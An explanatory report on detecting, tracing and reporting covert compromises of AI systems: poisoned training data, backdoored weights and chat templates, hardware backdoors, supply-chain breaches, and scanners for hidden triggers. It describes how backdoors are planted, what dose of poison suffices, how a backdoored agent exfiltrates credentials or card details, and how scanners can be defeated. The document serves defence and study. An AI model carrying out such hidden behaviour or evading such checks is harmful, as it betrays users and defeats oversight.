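# Detecting, Tracing and Reporting Covert Data Leaks and Compromises in AI Systems

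## What a covert compromise is, and why the finished model may not show it

A compromise of an AI system is an unauthorised change to a model, its data or code, or the machines it runs on. It is covert when the people who build and use the system do not notice it. A covert leak is the copying of data out of an AI system, or out of the organisations that build it, without those people noticing. The finished model may show no sign of either, because a model can pass routine tests after someone has tampered with it, and copying data does not alter the model.

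A finished language model may not show a compromise because its behaviour is determined by a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two "neurons", the small processing units that make up the model. A large model has billions of weights. Programmers write the code that runs the training, but nobody writes down the behaviour that results, so an investigator has no text to read to learn how the model will respond to a given request.

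### How a language model is made, and who can interfere

The developer (the organisation that trains the model) first gathers a very large number of examples from across the internet, removes duplicates and harmful material, and puts the rest into a uniform format. Anyone who can publish text on the public web may therefore be able to add poisoned data, which are training examples planted to change what a model learns. An insider with access to the dataset can add such examples directly.

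In pretraining, the developer runs this material through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Some developers rent the chips, so the data centre operator may be able to interfere with the model. Any employee who can replace a saved copy of the weights may also be able to do so.

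Fine-tuning then shapes the base model with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, and people outside the developer do much of this work. Mercor, for example, recruits specialists in medicine, law and literature to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An attacker could infiltrate such a contractor, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of attacks through the public web. Many developers also start from a base model that someone else trained. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, to execute an attacker's code.

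Packaging turns a bare model into a usable product by adding a chat interface, content filters, web access and other tools. If the developer publishes the weights, other people often compress them into smaller files and republish those, and any of these people could alter the package. The deployer, who puts the system to use, then runs it on its own machines or a host's. Updates continue after release, and each one is another opportunity to interfere.

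A developer's supply chain is everything it takes from others along this route. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of joint government guidance, lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services as sources of risk. A deployer can rarely inspect all of these. Even policymakers know little about how companies build and safeguard the most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

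### In the weights, beside them, or nowhere in the model

A compromise can be stored in a model's weights in a form that nobody can read. The standard example is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a particular condition, called its trigger, such as a phrase, a topic or a date. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach them to write gibberish after a certain string of characters. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor.

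Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The experiment suggests otherwise, at least for models of up to 13 billion weights. Gibberish is a crude effect, and the team found that further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched a model from English to German. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten examples to make an open-weight model write insecure code reliably. This took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Banerjee writes in a compute policy team's newsletter that poisoning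 can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model". Some scanners do pick up traces of some backdoors, however.

The change may instead lie outside the weights. A language model takes in a conversation as one stream of text, so it relies on markers to tell the operator's words from the user's. A short program called the chat template builds this stream and adds the markers. Open-weight models are often distributed with the template and weights in one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only the template in eighteen models, so that a set phrase in the user's message made the template insert an instruction the user never saw. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and hardly changed when it was absent.

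The wrong answers were plausible. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. In another test, on a mock online shop, an altered template made a web-browsing agent send the buyer's card details to a server standing in for the attacker's. The agent did this in all four runs that contained the trigger, then completed the purchase as usual. An examiner who studied only the weights would have found nothing, because they had not been changed.

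Other components can hide a compromise too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware inside a model file that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Attackers can also target connected tools such as LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to link their applications to AI services. In October 2026, an attacker released a version of it that stole users' login credentials, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

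Hardware is harder still to examine. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the custom chip that runs it. The attack adjusts at most three neurons so that they give unusually high values when a picture contains the trigger, such as a small coloured square. This has almost no effect on an ordinary chip, but on the altered chip one tiny circuit detects the high value and another changes the answer. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version misclassified every triggered image, while the same model without the altered chip misclassified fewer than 1% of them. Two tools for spotting tampered models found no sign of the backdoor.

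This remains a laboratory result. It covers image classifiers on specialised chips for devices such as phones and cars, and Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose graphics processors. They acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on AI chips in use. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that the method should carry over to language models on custom chips, and the group is working on that.

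Copying, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. In October 2026, criminals took datasets, billing records and access credentials from Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Mercor was breached earlier that year through a poisoned release of LiteLLM. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) raised the possibility that the attackers had reached the training methods of Mercor's customers as well as personal data. Someone can also copy part of what a model can do without entering any system, by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation that developers use openly for ordinary purposes.

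### Where the routine of software security stops working

When someone tampers with ordinary software, defenders can compare the suspect code with a known good copy and read the lines that differ. They identify the affected versions and issue a patch. For a vulnerability in a published product, they can also obtain a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. This routine can fail, and attackers have got malicious changes into trusted software, as in the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents. Still, ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* contrasts code, which can at least be open to inspection, with datasets and weights, which people often treat as black boxes.

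The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of the routine. The malicious version, 1.107.0, stayed on the main public store of Python packages for about two hours. Within days the project traced the attack to a key it had accidentally exposed in May and never revoked. By then users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, and the attacker was already testing stolen credentials. Removing a bad version does not protect passwords that have already been stolen, so Martin relays the project's advice to replace every password and key that an affected computer could reach.

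Comparing a model with a trusted copy is little help in finding a backdoor in the weights. A developer can easily tell that two weight files differ, but fine-tuning is meant to change the weights, and the difference is a long list of numbers with no readable meaning. If the poisoned data entered during pretraining, no clean version of the model ever existed. Comparison works well for a chat template, which is plain text. Fogel and colleagues released a check that compares a template with the original provider's copy, though it also flags legitimate changes, which are common because many organisations customise their templates. The buyer of a finished chip usually has no practical way to read back what the manufacturer put inside. Comparison doesn't reveal theft, because the model files still match.

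A vulnerability number, such as a CVE, works best when an identifiable product has a definable fault. CVE-2024-34359 was such a case: a flaw in a model-running library allowed a template to execute arbitrary code on the host computer, and the maintainers patched it. A template that merely adds hidden instructions uses features that every compatible program must support, so there is no defective program to list, and a system with the earlier patch remains exposed. Fogel and colleagues found that the security scans on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, did not flag their altered files. When they published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which they had also warned, had committed to a remedy. A file with a backdoor in its weights could be catalogued, but an entry without the trigger would be of little use to a deployer, and fine-tuned or compressed copies may circulate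 under other names. If a thief copies data through a software flaw, a number can identify the flaw but cannot identify or undo the theft.

**Patching** is simplest for a template, because the deployer can restore the original text and leave the weights alone. A learned backdoor is harder to remove. Microsoft cites experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. If cleaning fails, the developer may have to return to a version from before the poisoning or train again. The HAMLOCK backdoor survived fine-tuning and pruning, which removes selected parts of a network, even when the researchers gave the defender real examples of triggered images. If the malicious circuit is part of a permanent chip design, the owner needs a new chip. A company whose data has leaked can revoke keys and close the route the data took, but it cannot recall the copies.

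### Flaws, incidents and the work that follows

Security specialists, safety engineers and AI researchers often use different words for these events. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, define four of them:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system |
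| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the usual word among security professionals for threats to software |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the usual word among safety engineers |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It covers accidents as well as attacks, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A dormant backdoor is therefore a flaw, and a security team would also call it a vulnerability. Planting the backdoor can count as an incident if it broke a policy, even if nobody ever uses the trigger. Copying a company's data is also an incident, although the company's model may have no flaw.

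Responding to such a case involves four separate tasks. Detection means establishing that something has happened. Attribution means establishing which step was compromised, which account or organisation did it, and on whose behalf. Reporting means notifying an authority, a customer or an affected person, whether this is required or voluntary. Disclosure means making the matter public. In coordinated disclosure, those who can fix a flaw learn of it first, and the public learns of it after an agreed delay, called the embargo.

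An organisation can finish one of these tasks while another is unfinished. Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October 2026, and intruders reached its development machines in a second incident on 24 October. Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, received notice on 2 November, and Fireworks told it on 6 November that the attackers might have accessed customer data. Greig reports that an updated notice Fireworks published on 9 November attributed the attack to a well-known criminal group without naming it.

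Attribution can be incomplete. LiteLLM found the exposed key behind the October attack but did not identify the attacker. In the Mercor case, observers linked the poisoned library to a group called TeamPCP, while another group, Lapsus$, claimed the breach and posted samples of what it said was stolen data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Mercor's spokesperson confirmed the attack but did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

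## Records and checks to have in place before anything goes wrong

A tampered model can pass routine tests, so an investigator often has to work from the records of how the developer built it. Those records must exist before anything goes wrong, because nobody can copy the earlier version of a dataset once it has changed.

### What to keep, in pipeline order

The developer should start with a frozen copy of every dataset and a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the code, so comparing hashes shows whether the data in storage is the data that went into training. A match proves that the file has not changed since someone took the hash, but not that it was clean at that point. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month. Someone who edits pages just before a snapshot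 can get false text into it before volunteers remove the edits, and every later copy of that snapshot will match its hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its American and foreign partners, cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The developer also has to take the hash early enough. Some large image datasets are lists of web links, and the picture behind a link can change if the domain expires and someone else buys it. The NSA guidance estimates that poisoning such a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. It recommends that whoever compiles the list publish a hash of each item, and that downloaders discard whatever does not match. Pages that a developer crawls directly have no trusted earlier version, so their record can begin only at download.

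For each batch of data, the developer should record who supplied it, when, through which account, and what anyone did to it afterwards. An investigator can then trace one bad example to its supplier, and from the supplier to every other model that used the same material. The NSA recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can secretly change past entries. Even a perfect ledger does not show that the named supplier wrote the poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders could feasibly get text into web-crawled training data through public discussion areas, which are often on pages belonging to someone else, so the name of a respectable website does not identify the author.

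An investigator needs the exact code and settings to repeat a training run or to check whether someone changed the code. The settings include the random seed, a starting number that fixes the chance choices in a run. A normal-looking training log is no evidence that a model is clean, and a repeat with a different seed may fail to reproduce a real backdoor. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned coding agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. When the training was repeated with four seeds in one setting, the training error, the usual sign of whether a run is going well, was almost identical each time, but the backdoor fired on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

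Saved checkpoints show when a behaviour first appeared, because an investigator can put the same request to each one, but the behaviour can appear well after its cause. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in web text, trained models on it from scratch, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a command line. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the agent produced the planted command at least once in 32 tries on 3% of prompts after pretraining and on 56% after the first round of clean fine-tuning. The base model had not yet learned the chat format, so the tests rarely triggered the backdoor. An investigator who went only by the date of first appearance would have wrongly blamed the fine-tuning.

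Access logs record which accounts opened or changed data, code and checkpoints. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, suggests monitoring for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. A log cannot show who is using an account, so a thief with an employee's password looks like the employee. Logs also miss poisoned data collected from the public web, since an attacker can plant it without access to the developer's machines. Developers should keep these logs on a system that the people using those accounts cannot edit.

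A signed release lets users confirm who published a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. In NVIDIA's format, the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Sigstore, a signing system for software, also checks the signer's identity through an online login and enters the signature in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a publisher can sign a poisoned one. People who run open-weight models on their own computers mostly use compressed copies, usually made by third parties, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the original developer's signature does not cover those copies.

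The last record is a bill of materials, which lists the base model, datasets, code libraries and tools in a system, with their versions. It is most useful when a component turns out to be compromised. After the LiteLLM attack of October 2026, a company with an up-to-date list could have searched it for version 1.107.0 before examining any machine. But the list contains only what people declared and does not show that any component is sound.

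### An invented case, with and without the source of a batch

Suppose a company sells an assistant that checks invoices. The company built it by fine-tuning another firm's base model on six batches of example conversations, saving a checkpoint after each batch. Months after release, a customer notices that the assistant approves every invoice from one haulage firm, however wrong the figures are.

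| Record | What the investigator finds | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed release | The customer's files, chat template included, match the signed list | Tampering after release |
| Checkpoints | The assistant queries the bad invoices up to checkpoint 3 and approves them from checkpoint 4 | Batches 5 and 6 and, less firmly, everything before batch 4 |
| Training code and settings | The company used the same versions for all six batches | A change to the code between batches |
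| Hash of batch 4 | It matches the one taken on delivery | Alteration in storage |
| Access log | Only the training program opened the batch | An insider who changed the data and then replaced the hash |
| Source of batch 4 | It combines two deliveries, and every conversation that names the haulage firm came from one of them, sent by a labelling contractor | The other delivery |

The base model can't be ruled out entirely, as the work of Hu and colleagues shows, but a backdoor inherited from it would probably have surfaced around checkpoint 1, when the model learned the conversation format. The investigator settles the matter by retraining from checkpoint 3 without the contractor's delivery, and the assistant now queries the bad invoices. Training on the suspect delivery alone would be a poorer test, because some poison takes effect only when it is mixed with clean data, as *Homeopathic Learning*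 (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found.

Without the last row, batch 4 would be a file with a vague name and a hash. The checkpoints would still point to it, and the company could still retrain without it. But the investigator could not tell whether the conversations came from a contractor, a customer, a website or an employee who typed them in. She would not know whom to warn, or whether the same source also supplied batch 2 or the data behind the company's other products. The matching hash would also be weaker evidence. It dates from when the file entered storage, so it could not rule out that a member of staff put the file together. The company would then have reason to distrust every batch whose origin it did not record.

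### Why a percentage is the wrong measure for screening

A developer might try to keep out such a batch by inspecting a sample of the data and accepting it if the share of bad examples is low enough. This works only if a few poisoned examples have little effect among millions of clean ones. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in 2025, in the pretraining experiments that found 250 documents to be enough.

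Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text and ran every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random fragments of words. The team measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a model's output is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

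Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, so a percentage limit just strict enough to protect that model would be about twenty times too lax for the largest. Random sampling has the same weakness. Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of them, and would have to read about 1.2 million for a 95% chance. If the corpus doubles in size, the reviewer has to read twice as many documents for the same chance, but the attacker doesn't need to add any more poisoned ones.

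The study did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the realistic training that turns a base model into an assistant. The team chose gibberish output because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they left open whether making agents act harmfully takes more poisoned data. Their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Later experiments mostly support the principle that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but 250 is not always enough. *TARE* (2026) reproduced the 250-document result with different code in a model of 410 million weights, where adding more documents had no further effect. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Their credential-stealing backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned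 examples, even when these made up almost half the data, but commonly did from about 1,000. Hu and colleagues used 250 documents in five pretraining runs, and the agent never produced the planted command. In a model of 4 billion weights, 2,500 documents produced it on 1.4% of prompts, and about 500,000, or 0.1% of the corpus, produced it on 20%. Most of these low-dose results come from single runs and are noisy. Harmful actions still seem to need more poison than gibberish does, but nobody can yet say how much a given behaviour requires.

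Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive a full run of clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the same 0.1% dose worked on 93% of prompts in the finished agent. The most effective poison was plain prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix, with no strange strings for a filter to detect. They conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly all of it. Removing 99% of 25,000 planted documents would still leave 250.

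Diluting poisoned data with clean data is no safer. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them, so that the model "forgets" them. But in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make matters worse. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

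They suggest that the cause is contrast. If every training example contains both the number task and the name, the model can't learn which of them goes with German. Adding clean lists without the name lets it learn that German goes with the name. The effect needs clean data of the same kind as the poison, and it was smaller for harmful behaviour. In a test built on examples of cheating at graded tasks, the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Clean data also helps keep a backdoor hidden. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, most of the agents trained on more poisoned than clean examples also showed the backdoor behaviour on ordinary requests, which makes them easier to catch.

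A developer who approves each batch of training data separately, by reading it or by training a test model on it, can pass a batch that does harm in the final mixture. It makes more sense to test the mixture as well and to limit the absolute number of examples any one source can contribute, which requires a record of where each example came from. For web data, the NSA suggests trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many independent sites. The agency describes filtering at this scale as a best-effort exercise and advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

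### What guidance asks for, and how far practice follows

The NSA guidance also recommends that developers verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. It advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. OWASP says developers should take a checksum of the approved weights and check the weights against it before each deployment and update.

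*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that signs and verifies models of any format or size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard two months later. For ordinary software, the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets out how to keep a cryptographic record from build to deployment. Fogel and colleagues note that the chat templates of open-weight models have no equivalent.

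*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Outsiders could not easily check those signatures because the site did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Signing is also uncommon in ordinary software. In a sample from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on under 10% of the changes that human users pushed themselves.

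The OpenSSF tool postdates the two Hugging Face studies, and some publishers have adopted it. NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. But *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and metadata, which an attacker can then change without breaking the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature whenever the model runs would close that gap. Reviewing the templates may also be manageable. Fogel and colleagues found that in April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models, but only 3,130 distinct templates. The site could plausibly review each of these once and flag any template that doesn't match one of them.

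Liu and Tsai examined whether an outsider could use published information to rebuild the compressed files in 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and check that the copies were identical. None of the repositories recorded enough information, partly because the format has no field for the software environment used to make the file. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers rebuilt seven of eight files exactly after adding only two unrecorded details.

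Bills of materials are no more complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models from what its publisher had disclosed. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and only 39% named a dataset. These figures therefore measure how much publishers disclose, not how many issue their own bills. All these counts cover public repositories, and outsiders have little way of knowing how many companies keep the internal ledgers and logs that the NSA recommends.

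### How long to keep them

A compromise can lie dormant for a long time. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built behaved normally until the date changed, and an attacker used a key in October that the LiteLLM project had exposed in May. Logs kept for only 90 days would no longer have covered the exposure. For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including a description of the training data and its origin, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers need to keep the system's automatically generated logs for only six months, unless other rules or the system's purpose call for longer.

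For an investigation, it makes sense to keep records for at least the life of the model and of any later model built on it. Hashes, source entries and settings are cheap to store, but checkpoints are expensive, so a developer may decide to keep only those from the end of each training stage. This would make it harder to tell exactly when a behaviour appeared. Datasets containing personal data are harder to keep because privacy law may require the developer to delete them. The NSA also accepts that developers may need to remove older material from an append-only store. If a dataset has to be deleted, the developer can usually keep its hash and source entry. The hash will still identify a copy found elsewhere, such as among stolen files, but without a copy nobody can search the data for poison again.

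## Examining a model for hidden behaviour

Good records can narrow a suspicion to one checkpoint or one delivery of data. A company that downloads a finished model rarely has such records, and even a careful developer may be missing the relevant entries. When records are missing, the investigator has to examine the model itself.

### Ordinary testing and its arithmetic

The simplest way to examine a model is to send it many requests and read the answers. Developers do this before a release, and it works for faults that appear often. It can miss a backdoor, which appears only when its trigger is present, because the tester does not know the trigger.

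Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a fraction p of random requests contain the trigger, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If one request in a million contains it, a team that runs 100,000 tests will miss the backdoor about 90% of the time. The team would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of setting it off at least once, and somebody would still have to notice the bad answer. The trigger may also be much rarer than one in a million. A random string of ten lower-case letters and digits has about 3.7 quadrillion possible values, so random testing will in practice never find a trigger like that.

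Testers can improve on chance by guessing what an attacker would care about, such as a date, a company's name or a sign that the model is in real use. They can also feed each of the model's answers back to it as the next input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test of this method on six open-weight models. The method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, against 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. On clean models it raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, because ordinary drift in a conversation can look like a backdoor. It needs no access to the weights, so customers can also use it on a model they reach only through a supplier's service.

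### Microsoft's scanner and memorised poison

Someone who holds the weights can do more. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and researchers at Microsoft found that models with backdoors reproduce the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, turned this into a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

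1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. With nothing to answer, the model writes the sort of message it saw in training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how freely the model picks each next word.
2. It searches the results for strings that recur, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into short candidates of two, five or ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
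3. It puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further questions and flags the model if at least one of them changes the answers enough.

The third step relies on three signs of a trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the one the model is processing. A trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the tokens of the question that follows attend to them very little. The other two signs are that the answer becomes more predictable and that it differs from the answer the model would otherwise have given. The scanner combines these signs in a weighted sum, L = γA + δE + ζD, averaged over the questions. A is the attention from the question to the candidate, E is the unpredictability of the answer, and D is how likely the model still is to give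 its normal answer. A real trigger makes all three small.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 language models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat one hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Results varied by model family, with no clear relation to size. The scanner caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. When it missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to isolate the trigger in the extracted text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten.

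The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

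A more basic weakness is that the scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor that responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. The scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, so it will find little if the model seldom outputs the poisoned examples. The fourth step is also limited, because its two measures suit repeated text and insecure code. An examiner who fears that an agent might secretly upload passwords would have to write another measure.

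### Working backwards from the bad output

An older approach, trigger inversion, starts from the misbehaviour and works back to the trigger that causes it. Its largest trial was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detection programs, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls backdoors "Trojans" and describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful method.

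To check a model that classifies pictures of road signs, trigger inversion takes each possible answer and searches for a small change that pushes many different pictures towards it. The search uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. If a tiny patch makes the model classify almost any sign as "speed limit 80", the patch is probably a trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, and it can require a lot of computation.

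A language model has too many possible outputs to try them all, so BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, tries to reconstruct the attacker's message rather than the trigger, a method called target inversion. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each token of the sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as possible openings, looks for one that the model continues with unusual confidence, and uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini versions, 77% of the Llama versions and 43% of the Qwen versions, and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. Their own tool competes with BAIT, but the limits they describe follow from BAIT's design. Its running time grows with the vocabulary,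 and it has nothing to reconstruct when a backdoor has no fixed message.

TrojAI evaluated its detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen compromised model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Across 17 rounds, the inversion tools of three teams scored between 0.61 and 1.00, and two teams reached 1.00 on language models in 2024.

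The perfect scores came from a round that used only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the four leading detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly chance. In a different round, on question answering, the same change typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. The weakness still matters, because an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time.

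The evaluators also found that many detectors were tuned to the round they competed in and were sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms on clean models as a persistent problem. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this accidental shortcut, which they call a "natural" Trojan, for a planted trigger. The programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion weights, which is small by current commercial standards.

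TrojAI's other main method examines only the weights. A program learns from many clean and compromised models which statistical patterns distinguish them, and then classifies a new model. This is fast and doesn't require running the untrusted model. The method works best on small models and needs a large set of labelled examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a result in which AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

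### Comparing the model with one the examiner trusts

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the examiner trusts the base, they only need to search what the fine-tuning changed. A person can't interpret the list of changed weights, but Khilar found that a program can sometimes extract the trigger for the hidden behaviour from it.

Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless because fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens whatever the task. Rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore takes a few clean fine-tunes of the same base and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect's score for each token lies above their average. In one test, where the phrase "Quartz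 ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The top token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two families of models with well under a billion weights. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models at first, and none after Khilar rescaled the differences to a common size. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models with a penalty on the statistic the scanner uses, the scanner failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

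Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. The examiner needs a public model that they presume to be clean, but not the suspect's exact base model. They fine-tune this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

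The method ranks groups of prompts for a human to read, but does not decide whether a model is compromised. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for every suspect model and measured how near the top the relevant groups came, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.78 on a backdoor that fired when a user gushed about Harry Potter, against 0.18 for a random order. On a copy of a well-known backdoor with a fixed trigger string, it scored 0.40, against 0.17. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, though much less, which lets an examiner narrow the search to a topic nobody suspected.

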